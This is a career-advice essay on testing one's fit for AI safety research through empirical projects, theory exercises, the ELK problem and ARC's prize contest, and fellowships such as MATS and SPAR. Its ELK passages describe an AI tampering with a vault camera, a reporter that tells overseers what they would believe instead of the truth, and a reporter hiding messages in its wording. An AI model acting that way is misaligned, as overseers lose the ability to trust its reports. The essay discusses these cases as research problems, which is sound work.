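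Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate rapidly without humans. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures. They had no access to Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and newer models may have better judgment. The result is also consistent with the study by Chen and colleagues described earlier, in which agents did well on problems where a benchmark defined success. The agents in the two NeurIPS projects did badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence.

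Coding agents let the graduate finish projects faster, so she can try more of them. An experiment that might once have taken her a week to code may now take an afternoon. But a finished project is now weaker evidence of her engineering skill, because the agent could have done all the engineering. Nanda found one group of his MATS scholars strikingly better than the group six months before it, and he credits a good part of the improvement to better language models. The amount of work a newcomer finishes therefore partly reflects which model they used and when.

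The choice of question also matters more than it used to. If the graduate picks a task with a ready-made score, such as raising a model's accuracy on a benchmark, an agent can search for improvements and she may never have to make a hard decision. To answer a question like "Why does this model change its answer?", she has to decide what would count as an explanation.

### What to write down

Someone using a short project to test their fit needs to keep a log, because the finished project won't show how they made decisions. The research lead at Timaeus keeps one detailed enough to reconstruct the finer points of a plot months later.

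*Time from question to first result* runs from when she writes down the question to when she gets the first number that could have changed her mind. Perez's 16-hour limit for frequent experiments is a rough ceiling for a small project. When exploring, Nanda aims for a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick enough. If an agent writes the code, a slow first result usually means that the question was too big or too vague. That is useful to know because narrowing a question is a research skill.

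*Hypotheses discarded.* She lists each explanation she considered and what ruled it out. Nanda recommends spending five minutes before each test on ways the hypothesis could be false. If she has discarded nothing after 20 hours, she probably hasn't tried very hard to prove herself wrong. A long list isn't necessarily a good sign either. Kirgis and colleagues' agents discarded many hypotheses using tests too weak to rule them out, so the entry should also record the smallest effect each test could have detected.

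*Response to a null result.* Most projects produce at least one experiment that shows no effect, and she should record what she did in the hour after seeing it. It is a promising sign if she read the raw outputs, checked whether the experiment could have worked at all, or asked what else would explain the result. Running a larger version of the same experiment is sometimes right, but it is also an easy way to avoid thinking about the result.

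She notes where the idea for the next experiment came from, including whether she had it before asking an agent or a mentor. Planning the next run while the current one is still going suggests both interest and some early research taste. The idea may well be bad, as most beginners' ideas are, so she also notes what it led to.

Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first, because the faster skills are easier to learn and make a good base for it. This is good advice about what to practise, but it isn't a reason to leave taste out of a test of fit, particularly when agents are taking over many of the faster skills. The last two entries give the person testing her fit a first look at her taste without requiring a brilliant idea.

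### One project as a log

The numbers in this example are invented. The graduate wants to study sycophancy by testing whether a small chat model abandons a correct factual answer more often when the user who objects sounds certain. She predicts that it will do so 60% of the time when the user sounds certain and 40% when the user sounds hesitant. To pass her own test, by hour 20 she must understand at least one surprising result well enough to predict the result of a new experiment. She will count it against continuing if the agent proposes every experiment after the first.

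| Hours | What she does | What she writes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Chats with the model, then writes down the question, the prediction and the pass mark | Expects 60% against 40% |
| 2–5 | Has an agent write a script that objects to 400 correct answers, half with certainty and half with hesitation | First result at hour 5: 58% against 55%, so no clear difference |
| 5–8 | Reads 60 of the conversations | The script counts every apology as giving in, even when the model repeats its answer. Corrected result: 31% against 29%. Drops the certainty hypothesis |
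| 8–9 | Sorts the same conversations by what the user said | The model gives in to 45% of objections that name a wrong answer and 15% of those that don't. Her own idea |
| 9–13 | Tests this on 400 new questions | Predicts 45% against 15%, gets 44% against 17% |
| 13–17 | Has the user mention a wrong answer but express doubt about it, on 200 more questions | 38%. The model may be repeating an answer it has just seen, rather than deferring to the user |
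| 17–20 | Writes two pages and reviews her decisions | Next: mention the wrong answer much earlier in the conversation |

The corrected null result at hour 8 is useful because the test was strong enough to detect the 20-point gap she predicted. With 200 questions in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, so a 20-point gap would have been more than four standard errors wide. She can safely drop that prediction, although a gap of five points could still exist. At hour 17, the difference between 44% and 38% could easily be chance, but 38% is far above the 17% for objections that name no answer. So she has good evidence that mentioning an answer matters, but she hasn't yet shown that the user's opinion adds anything.

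She passed her mark, because a pattern she found in the old data correctly predicted the new data. When the first result disappointed her, she read the conversations and found an error that had nearly doubled the rate of giving in. She also thought of the next experiment each time. It doesn't matter for a test of fit if someone has already published the finding, and Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty in throwaway projects. She should go on to a 40-to-60-hour project, preferably on a different topic and with comments from an experienced researcher. One project on a question that happened to work out doesn't justify a two-year commitment.

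The same project could instead end in a verdict against her fit. Suppose the first five hours go the same way, but she then asks the agent what to do about the null result. It suggests repeating the experiment on three larger models, which takes until hour 16. The rates vary between models, but certainty never seems to matter. She spends the remaining time on a neat report with four charts and a list of caveats about model size and language. She never opens the conversations, so the script's mistake about apologies affects every number. All the later experiments were the agent's idea. The log also records that she found the prospect of reading model outputs dull.

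The second project failed by the criteria she set, in much the same way as the agents' papers did. It would still look more impressive than the first to a casual reader, because it covers four models and has better charts. Given the failure, she shouldn't start a longer empirical project yet.

Even so, the failure is weak evidence that empirical work doesn't suit her. A mentor could teach her in about a minute to read the outputs first. The sensible response is another 20-hour project on a new topic, with two extra rules. She must read 50 outputs before repeating any experiment, and she can't ask the agent what to do next. If her choices improve, the first result mostly reflected inexperience. If she follows the rules but still doesn't know what to do next and still dislikes looking at the data, she has a better reason to try theory or look for a role in which someone else chooses the experiments.

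### Separating a person's judgment from an agent's work

It makes more sense for the graduate to share the work with a coding agent than to ban agents, which would test her own skill better but make the project less like the job. She decides which question to ask, what data to use, what would count as success and when to give up, and the agent writes the code. She should still read that code. If an agent wrote most of a key experiment, Nanda recommends reimplementing it by hand before publishing, in case it has a bug. Doing this once per project would also show her whether she could have built the experiment herself, which matters if she later applies for jobs that use coding tests.

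Once someone testing her fit has seen an AI agent's suggestion, she can't tell whether she would have thought of it herself. So at each decision, she writes down her own proposal, with the time, before asking the agent for one. After two or three projects, she might have ten pairs of proposals. She can put them in the same format, remove the labels and ask an experienced researcher to pick the better one in each pair. If her proposals were no better than the agent's, she would win eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18. Six wins out of ten would be little evidence either way, but the researcher's reasons could still teach her a lot.

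She can also practise judging which flaws in a finished draft matter most. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught many of the flaws that human experts did, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The graduate could ask a model for 20 criticisms of her write-up, choose the one that most weakens her conclusion, and then ask a researcher to choose from the same list. Nanda recommends a similar exercise for research ideas. A newcomer rates each idea out of ten before seeing a mentor's ratings, then discusses the biggest disagreements with the mentor. If her ratings move closer to the mentor's over several rounds, she is at least learning that mentor's taste.

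Finally, she could run a small version of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. She would give an agent her original question, the same model and a similar budget, and let it work alone. A researcher would then compare the two reports without knowing which was hers. In the first version of the sycophancy project, her advantage would probably be the corrected script and the discovery about named answers, unless the agent found them too. If the agent's report is just as good, she may have added little, or her question may have been so well defined that there was little to add. Repeating the comparison with a vaguer question would help her tell which.

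## Short projects in theory and in conceptual work

In the sycophancy project, the graduate found the mistake in her script by reading just 60 conversations. Mistakes in theoretical and conceptual work are rarely so easy to find. She could spend two weeks on a definition of deception that leaves out the hard cases, or on an essay whose main premise experts rejected years ago, without seeing a surprising number that would make her suspect a problem.

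Some researchers deliberately choose problems that can't be solved by trial and error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if they can see what goes wrong and keep fixing it, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should mostly study cases where they can't. Work on those cases is hard to evaluate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, warns in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that alignment theory has no natural feedback loops for telling whether an insight matters, which he thinks makes it very easy to spend years on "fake progress".

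A two-week test has the same weakness unless the graduate arranges a way to catch her mistakes, such as comparing her work with a published proof or discussing it with someone who disagrees with her. She also needs an idea of what to do in the first hour. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) observes that many people can picture empirical research but can't picture theory as concretely, so they don't know how to start or doubt that anyone can make progress.

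### Proving a lemma before reading its proof

A lemma is a small result that a longer proof relies on. The graduate picks one from a paper, covers the proof, and tries to prove the lemma herself. She then checks her attempt against the published proof. A good choice is a lemma that an expert could prove in under an hour.

For example, developers sometimes improve a model's answers by sampling n of them and keeping the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. How far does this move the model from its original behaviour? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and average this over the answers that the new procedure gives. If no two answers ever tie, the result is

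ln n − (n − 1)/n

She begins with the easiest case, n = 1. The formula gives zero, which is right, because keeping the best of one answer changes nothing. Then she allows herself two hours for a proof and writes down every attempt, including failed ones.

The step to find is that only an answer's rank matters. Let x be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below x only if all n do, which has probability xⁿ, so its rank has density nxⁿ⁻¹. That density is also how many times likelier an answer of rank x has become. The divergence is therefore

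∫ nxⁿ⁻¹ ln(nxⁿ⁻¹) dx, for x from 0 to 1

which works out to the formula above. For n = 16 it is about 1.8.

If she is still stuck after two hours, she uncovers one line of the published proof, tries again, and notes how many lines she needed. Once she has a proof, she drops an assumption, such as the one that rules out ties, and checks whether the formula still holds. If the model gives the same answer every time, keeping the best of 16 answers changes nothing, but the formula still gives 1.8, so with ties it is only an upper limit. For a mathematics graduate, finding that example is better evidence of fit than doing the integral, which is routine.

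Finally, she asks what the divergence would be if the developer kept the second-best answer instead. With two samples, the second best is the worst, so by symmetry the divergence should be the same as for the best of two, about 0.19. Any general formula she derives has to give this value for two samples.

One lemma is too few, since she may have seen the trick before or happen to miss it. Three or four from different papers would fit into a couple of weekends. She should log how many hints she needed, whether she found her false steps before the published proof exposed them, and whether she wanted to try the small cases. *How to ground your ideas?*, a researcher's advice from 2026, describes students, especially those with a theoretical background, who resist turning an idea into a toy model because it seems less magical once it is concrete. Someone who looks down on working through the simplest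 cases will probably make slow progress in theory.

The exercise can't test whether she would choose a result worth proving, because she already has the result and its assumptions from the paper. She needs an open problem to test that.

### Proposing a method and then breaking it

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, poses an open problem that a newcomer can work on for a few days. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, using controls too complicated for people to follow. People watch through a camera, but a thief or the AI itself could tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. If it can forecast the picture even when the camera has been tampered with, it presumably contains some information about the tampering. The problem,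 known as ELK, is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions truthfully using the information in the predictor.

Researchers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that. Their answers differ only when the video misleads the person, which is when an accurate answer matters most.

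Work on the problem is like a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method that should favour the translator, and a "breaker" then describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would favour the simulator. A theorist can discard a bad idea in an afternoon this way because, as Christiano explains in *My research methodology*, it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice.

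In one proposal, the builder penalises any reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until the tenth is too quick for the camera to catch. What happens in the vault hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the translator's answers hardly change either, but the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe".

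The breaker replies that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would barely change the internal state but would greatly change what it describes. A truthful translator's answers would also have to change sharply, so the penalty could favour the simulator.

The graduate could spend 30 hours on this:

1. She spends about ten hours on the report and on the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which lists nine awkward features of a situation that a new method has to survive.
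2. For the next ten, she plays the breaker. ARC later published the main families of methods that people had proposed, each with a counterexample. She reads a method, covers the counterexample, and gives herself an hour to find one.
3. In the last ten, she proposes a method of her own, precisely enough that someone could implement it, and then tries to break it. She sends the method and her best counterexample to a theorist.

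A newcomer's log should show what she does after an idea fails. In a good example of a repair from ARC's collection, several people suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, since true answers should be more useful. A dishonest reporter could beat this by hiding information in its choice of words. Some entrants anticipated this and stripped out the wording, then required the answers to be consistent with one another. The breaker then needs a subtler counterexample, such as a reporter that hides information in claims about the dark side of the moon, which no observation contradicts. A promising newcomer asks why the first version failed and changes the method to remove the cause. It is a worse sign if each new version only forbids the last counterexample.

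The game suits some theorists better than others. A reader of ARC's results objected that a method which must work for every conceivable model can't assume anything about how models are built, and that the most promising solutions need such assumptions. If the graduate keeps wanting to object that real networks aren't like that, she may dislike worst-case analysis rather than theory in general, and she should try another theoretical problem before giving up on the field.

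ARC's own research has also shifted towards explaining why neural networks behave as they do. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the underlying activity in a way that suggests another exercise, which is to predict the result of a small computational experiment by reasoning about the process before running it. For example, near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n being prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about 0.52% of values of n. A computer count gives about 0.7%.

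To explain the gap, she might notice that if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then cuts it by a quarter, because when n isn't a multiple of 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. Larger primes make smaller corrections, and all the corrections together multiply the first guess by about 1.32, giving 0.69%. Many mathematics graduates know this example, so she should pick an experiment whose answer she doesn't know. This kind of test is rare in theoretical work because she can find out by computer within seconds that she is wrong, and then has to work out why.

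### The 2022 prize contest

In January and the first half of February 2022, ARC offered outsiders prizes for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). To win at least $5,000, an entrant had to propose a method that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. A method could win even if ARC then broke it with a new counterexample. People could also submit a rough outline, and if ARC had time, it would reply with a verdict ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify".

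The Alignment Research Center judged the first 30 proposals in January. They came from 25 people, eight of whom won a total of $70,000. By the end, it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, or $274,000 altogether. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the $50,000 offered for an especially promising new idea.

Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would resemble each other. Although disappointing for the research, this is encouraging for the contest as a test of fit, because a newcomer who independently arrives at an idea that full-time theorists took seriously has done something close to the job. ARC said it wasn't trying to reward only new ideas, because it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to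 start contributing.

Losing was much weaker evidence than winning. ARC warned that the absence of a prize wasn't a consistent signal about a proposal's value. It had made many fuzzy judgment calls, its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to correct its mistakes.

Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He has almost no formal technical education and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on it, some of them while out walking. But he had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety with Christiano, who ran ARC, so his result doesn't show that any bright outsider could do the same. He didn't think his proposals were real progress on alignment. He had mainly wanted to understand why the problem was hard, and felt that he had.

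During the contest, someone who worked at ARC suggested a test for people with a degree in mathematics or computer science who were new to alignment. They would be a "pretty good fit" if they came up with a decent proposal after spending about ten hours on the report, ten clearing up confusions and ten on the proposal. The same person stressed that people who need longer may still make good researchers. The timetable for the 30-hour exercise above comes from this test. ARC no longer judges entries, so the graduate needs a theorist to say what counts as a decent proposal, and the two should agree on this before she starts.

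### ARC's signs of fit and the PhD benchmark

80,000 Hours' guide to technical careers includes two other measures of fit for theory, so newcomers often come across them. The first is ARC's list of four signs: creativity; experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts; broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science; and having thought a lot about alignment. The second is whether a person could have got into a top 10 PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had optimised their undergraduate years for it.

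The four signs come from *ARC is hiring!*, the Alignment Research Center's post for a hiring round in early 2022. ARC had two research staff then and hoped to add one or two. The round was open to anyone excited about alignment, with or without research experience, and the post said the four signs might make someone an especially good fit. The post is less demanding than the summary. As an example of creativity, ARC mentioned having ideas for strategies or counterexamples "even if they don't work". A newcomer who found counterexamples to several of other people's methods but never found a good method of her own would still have shown some of what ARC was looking for.

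That round closed long ago. A later one, announced in the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, paused in January 2024. By the time ARC posted *Researcher (expression of interest)*, its work had run into concrete problems in mathematics, theoretical computer science and machine learning. ARC's current hiring page doesn't list the four signs. It says that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, in a field such as mathematics, physics or computer science, and that experience with machine learning helps but isn't necessary. Most of the team first came as visiting researchers, usually for ten weeks, and the requirements are much higher for people who want a permanent post straight away.

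So the four signs no longer indicate whether ARC would hire someone, though they still describe the work fairly well. The exercises above test the first two. The other two take years to acquire, so lacking them is not evidence that a newcomer is a poor fit.

The PhD benchmark is harder to use because it depends on a path the person didn't take. 80,000 Hours calls it "a decent indication" and lists it among several rough ways to guess. The graduate can make it more concrete by asking two lecturers who have sent students to such programmes how she compares with those students at the same stage. If she clearly compares well, that is a good reason to spend 30 hours on ELK. If she clearly doesn't, she should lower her estimate of her fit for theorem-proving, but not for conceptual work. Karnofsky worries that people who could make progress on broad questions about AI rule themselves out for lack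 of "outlier mathematical ability", which he doesn't think most of those questions require.

### Forty hours on one argument

Conceptual work has no proof to uncover, and counterexamples are rarely decisive, so the best available source of correction is a person who knows the argument and believes it. In the exercise below, such a person responds to the graduate's work three times, first within about eight hours.

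| Hours | What she does | What can correct her |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Restates one published argument on a single page, as numbered premises and a conclusion | The author, or someone who defends the argument, says whether the summary is right |
| 8–20 | Picks one premise that the conclusion needs, and writes down her best objection | Published replies, which she reads only after writing her own |
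| 20–26 | Turns the objection into two pages and sends them to someone who holds the view | That person's answer |
| 26–36 | Revises the objection, or abandons it and explains why | The same person, who says whether the new version meets the answer |
| 36–40 | Compares the last version with the first, and reviews her log | Her forecast from hour 8 of what the reply would be |

Many objections fail at the restatement. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control "break down" before AI is broadly superhuman. One reader took this to mean that current models would stay aligned in the other 70–80% of cases, and objected that Christiano had just written that modern AI systems aren't aligned. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. The reader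 said this cleared up most of the confusion, then asked a more interesting question. Most of what companies do to align their models is reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, so why did Christiano's three categories of alignment research leave it out?

That exchange took a few paragraphs. If the reader had instead written a 20-page critique of the first interpretation, all of it would have rested on a misreading. The graduate should therefore wait to start on her objection until someone has accepted her summary. Authors are busy, so she should send one page, ask only whether it is right, and have in mind a second person who holds the same view in case the author doesn't reply.

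Suppose she chooses the same essay and attacks a different premise. Christiano argues that researchers can do much of the thinking for a backup plan now, because broadly superhuman AI will probably not look very different from today's. One of his reasons is that his 2016 description of advanced AI fits 2026 well. She objects that one forecaster's success is weak support when other people were making different forecasts at the time. Suppose her reader answers that the plan depends only on future systems being neural networks trained in roughly the present way, not on the forecast being right in detail. She would then do better to ask which changes in training would make the plan useless, and whether any of them looks likely, than to defend her point about forecasters, even though that point is still true.

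*A sharper question* like that one is the most reliable sign of progress. At hour 8 she doubted a forecast in general, and by hour 36 she can name the specific developments that would settle the disagreement. *A changed expert opinion* is stronger evidence but rarer. She can check for this by asking her reader how likely they think the premise is, before they see her two pages and again after the revision. A move from 80% to 75% may be politeness. It is more convincing if the reader rewords the argument or passes her objection to a colleague. The result can also be good if the reader refutes her objection completely, provided she understands why it failed and can say what she would look at next.

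Neither fluent prose nor praise from friends is a sign of progress. A person can write a clear and elegant essay against a premise that nobody holds, and friends who already share the conclusion are unlikely to notice. It is a bad sign if the essay keeps getting longer while its objection stays the same, or if the writer can't say what reply would change her mind.

Karnofsky suggests a longer series of tests for questions such as how difficult alignment will be. The person first tries to imagine working on the question for a whole day. If that seems possible, they read enough to get started, then free up one day and see whether they can do two hours of focused work. They then try to do at least 60 such hours over four weeks, and after that spend several months working toward a rough draft that makes one useful point. It is reasonable to stop at any step that isn't working, though he allows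 a couple more tries at the one-day test. He expects most people to stop by the end of that test, before they have risked their job.

These tests are good at quickly finding people who can't bear the work. But until the draft is finished, they mostly measure whether someone keeps going and feels they are making progress. By Karnofsky's account, fake progress is very easy in this field, and it probably feels much like real progress. Someone could pass the first four steps and learn only months later that their main idea was confused. The graduate can avoid most of this risk by doing the 40-hour exercise during the four weeks, so that she hears from someone who disagrees with her before she commits to the months of work.

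### How long is long enough

The exercises so far take between a weekend and 40 hours, which is long enough to learn whether she can follow, repair and criticise other people's ideas, but too short to learn whether she will have important ideas of her own.

A newcomer with about three years of savings asked Wentworth how many weeks to spend on alignment before applying for a grant, and suggested eight. Another researcher replied that eight weeks was on the short side for doing anything at all, given the time it takes to get started, but probably enough to write up one's models of the problem and a strategy for grantmakers to judge. Large insights or significant progress usually took that researcher about three months, so someone testing for those should allow 12 to 16 weeks.

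This is one person's impression, but it suggests that eight weeks without a large insight is only weak evidence of poor fit. Suppose someone well suited to theory has a large insight every 13 weeks on average, at random times, and someone poorly suited has one every two years. The chance of having none in eight weeks is e^(−8/13), or 54%, for the first person and 93% for the second. If the graduate began with a 30% chance of being well suited, eight weeks without a large insight should lower that chance only to about 20%, and sixteen weeks to about 13%. An insight within the first eight weeks should raise it to roughly 73%, if another theorist agrees that the insight is a large one.

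A newcomer will also be slower than an experienced researcher at first, so a summer without results is even weaker evidence of poor fit than these figures suggest. Sixteen weeks is about 0.3 of a year, more than half the ten-year gain of 0.55 from the two-week test in the earlier example. She shouldn't spend that long until the shorter exercises have gone well, and even then she should preferably not work alone.

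If she does take eight weeks, she should judge her work by what she can produce in that time. She could write two pages on what makes the problem hard, what she would try and why, then ask two people with different views whether the plan makes sense on any reasonable view of alignment. Wentworth advised the newcomer to put more effort into writing up the process than the results, because a grantmaker is then less likely to reject a good candidate. Writing up the process also helps with a private test of fit, because a reader can see good judgment in an honest account of five failed approaches.

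### When an AI could have written it

A finished proof is no longer such good evidence that its author can prove things, because an AI system might have produced it. A competent essay is even easier to get from AI. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work and that its researchers already use them extensively. ARC also wants an engineer to help automate its research further. Christiano is less optimistic about conceptual work. He thinks AI's strategic decisions and conceptual research may remain "slop" that merely performs well in the short term, even as AI speeds up other research.

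A graduate who goes into theory will work with AI, and so will everyone she competes with, so unaided attempts might seem pointless as a test. If a model proves in one minute a lemma that defeated her for two hours, that alone is little evidence about her fit. It matters more whether she can tell that the proof is right and that it proves what she needed.

Attempting a proof unaided is still a good way to test fit. Someone who has struggled with the best-of-n lemma knows why it needs the assumption about ties, and is more likely to notice when a model's proof makes the same assumption about a real system without stating it. The attempt also shows whether she can stand being stuck. If an AI supplies the next step every few minutes, she won't learn this until she reaches a problem that the AI can't solve either.

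A researcher testing her fit should do each exercise alone first and save a dated copy, then repeat it with an AI. Comparing the two versions shows what she adds. If the second is longer but uses the same idea, the AI has mostly saved her time. If the AI replaced her idea with a better one, she should check whether she can explain why it is better without looking at the AI's version.

She can test her checking skills separately. A friend who knows mathematics collects eight correct proofs of about the right difficulty, some of them written by a model, and slips an error into four. The graduate knows that four are wrong and has to say which. If she guesses, she has a 1 in 70 chance of identifying all four and about a 1 in 4 chance of identifying at least three. Finding all four is therefore good evidence that she can check proofs, but finding only three isn't unless she can also point to the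 false line in each.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a poor choice for the version of the test that uses AI. Its proposals and their counterexamples have been public since 2022, so a model may reproduce one from its training data that could be mistaken for a new idea. A question that a supervisor or another theorist came up with last week is safer.

Someone testing her fit for conceptual work should send her reader the argument in numbered lines instead of a polished essay, so that good prose, which a language model can supply to anyone, gives her no advantage. If the reader finds her objection obvious, she can ask a language model for ten objections to the same premise and see whether hers is among them. If it is, she has shown that she understands the debate but not yet that she can add to it.

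AI help is most useful for testing definitions. For the planned 80-hour project on deception, the graduate can ask a model to prove that some simple algorithm never deceives anyone under her definition, and she may get a proof within minutes. Then she looks for a conversation in which the algorithm obviously misleads its user. She can go through several definitions in a week this way, whereas without the model she might have spent most of the 80 hours on proofs before starting that search.

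## Trial collaborations and research fellowships

In a trial collaboration, the graduate joins a more experienced researcher or a team on a project with a fixed end date, and either side can stop early. Her collaborators have to agree to this, and it takes more of their time than most of the earlier exercises, in which she works alone and an experienced researcher sees only the result. In return, she gets to watch someone better at the work make the same decisions she faces.

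### What a collaborator can see

When she ran the sycophancy project alone, she thought of each next experiment herself, but she couldn't tell whether a good researcher would have chosen a better one. With a mentor she can find out every week. She writes down her plan first, as with the coding agent, and asks for the mentor's plan before the mentor reads hers. At first the mentor's plan will usually be better, which is only weak evidence about her fit. The trend is more informative. Suppose the mentor prefers her plan in one of the first six weeks and in four of the last six. If she hadn't improved and those five weeks had fallen at random, there would be about a one in eight chance of four or more landing in the second half. That result is encouraging but far from proof, and she will probably learn more from the mentor's reasons than from the tally.

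A mentor also sees how she takes correction. If they tell her in week 2 to read the raw outputs before trusting a score, she will almost certainly do so for the rest of that experiment. A better sign is that she looks for a similar fault in a different kind of data in week 7, without a reminder. She should also note when she disagreed with the mentor and turned out to be right, since someone who accepts every suggestion may be easy to supervise without showing any judgment. In a post for applicants, MATS (2026) lists traits of fellows who do well, including willingness to revise or abandon initial ideas and the ability to work independently while seeking feedback strategically.

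A newcomer working alone can't easily tell whether three weeks on one question is fast or slow, but the fellowships give a rough idea of what is normal. MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through their 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, so a newcomer who is still changing her question in week 4 is not behind. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship for empirical safety research and reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from it. The rest had also passed a demanding selection, so finishing four months without a paper is nothing to be ashamed of.

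She will learn less about whether she can choose a problem. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who then shape the one they pick. MATS fellows usually scope a project with their mentor in the early weeks, and MATS expects high autonomy only from those who stay on for another six to 12 months. She can partly remedy this by asking her mentor not to give advice for the last two weeks while she picks and runs a follow-up herself.

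### Separating the mentor from the direction

A researcher learns more about her fit with a direction from a second trial if she changes mentors. Suppose the mentor, luck with the project, and her fit with the direction each account for a third of the variance in how well trials go. The result of one trial then has a correlation of 0.58 with her fit. If she does a second project with the same mentor and averages the two results, the correlation rises to 0.63. With a different mentor, it rises to 0.71, which is the most she could reach by staying with the first mentor, however many projects she did. Real trials are probably noisier, but changing mentors still helps as long as mentors affect how well trials go.

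In MATS's 2024 survey, early alumni reported that the mentors who gave them less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. Alumni were rating the value they received, which may differ from the quality of the research. A bad result under a mentor who had little time is therefore weak evidence about anything other than the mentoring.

The second project can be small, perhaps 20 to 40 hours, and what she keeps the same depends on her question. To learn whether the mentor was the problem, she should stay in the same direction and work with someone else. To learn whether theory suits her better than empirical work, she would ideally do one small project of each kind with the same mentor. Few mentors supervise both, so she may have to settle for two who give her about the same amount of time. If the empirical mentor meets her twice a week and the theorist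 cancels half their meetings, she will mostly have compared the mentors.

Another problem with doing two projects in sequence is that she will be better at research by the second. She can avoid this by doing them at the same time. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for three months. In 2025 it had no formal limit on how many projects a person could take, but its organisers said they would get in touch if the total passed 30 hours a week. Two projects at 10 hours a week each would take about 260 hours over the three months. The risk is that both go badly because she has too little time for either.

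Getting a second observer's view of a fellow takes less work than running a second project. MATS employs research managers who meet weekly with most fellows and mentors, so they can compare a fellow with people working under other mentors. MATS decides who may stay for the extension by combining the mentor's endorsement with a double-blind review of the fellow's written plan and poster. Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring a fellow they like, but the plan may still contain the mentor's ideas.

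She can also ask the mentor to compare specific skills, including how her own skills rank against each other. A generous mentor may rate her highly on everything, but the ranking is still informative. If an empirical mentor says she is best at making vague questions precise and worst at noticing when an experiment has gone wrong, she has a reason to try theory, even if the project succeeded.

The mentor may have seen less of the fellow's work than the fellow assumes. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. At that minimum, the mentor spends 12 hours with a fellow who works 480 hours. Her log from the solo projects is still useful, because without it the mentor can judge only what the fellow chose to bring to meetings.

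### Forms and current terms

The smallest trial is an informal month of work with one researcher. The candidate and the researcher agree on the terms themselves, and the candidate could reasonably propose working ten hours a week with a one-hour weekly meeting. To arrange the trial, the candidate sends a short message and a work sample, such as a two-page write-up on sycophancy. Researchers who get many such messages will decline or ignore most of them.

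Part-time programmes can match her with a project and someone to lead it. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, typically at five to 20 hours a week, and required no research experience. AI Safety Camp runs online, with small teams working on projects proposed by their leaders. It expected 10 hours a week from everyone in its 11th edition, which ran from January to April 2026. The project leader may have only a little more experience than she does. AI Safety Camp accepts research leads who are one year into a PhD or have completed an earlier camp, while SPAR typically looks for mentors with the experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. Working with them is a good way to find out whether she likes the work, but their ideas are a weaker standard for judging her own.

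Entry to SPAR depends heavily on which projects a person applies to. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project of autumn 2025 had 249 applications and the least popular had five. Applying to more projects also helped: 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. The first figure implies a chance of about 9% per application. If applications were independent, someone who applied to eight projects would then have about a 50% chance of getting a place. The actual rate was lower, presumably because mentors often look for the same skills. Several rejections from one round are therefore weaker evidence about fit than the same number of independent rejections would be. SPAR also warns that the gap between accepted and rejected applicants can be small.

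Full-time fellowships offer more training and better pay, but are much harder to enter. MATS ran its largest programme so far in the summer, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Terms change quickly, and MATS has raised its pay from $15,000 for those 12 weeks to $19,200 for the 12 weeks starting in January 2027. Applications for that round closed on 6 September, but MATS now runs three fellowships a year. Anthropic is taking applications for its January cohort until 18 October.

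| Form | Time | Pay | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal month | About 4 weeks, 5–10 hours a week | Usually none | A message and a sample of work |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week, remote | Volunteer | Separate application to each project; the mentor chooses |
| AI Safety Camp, January–April 2026 | About 3 months, 10 hours a week, online | No funds for stipends when it invited leads | Application to a project; the lead chooses |
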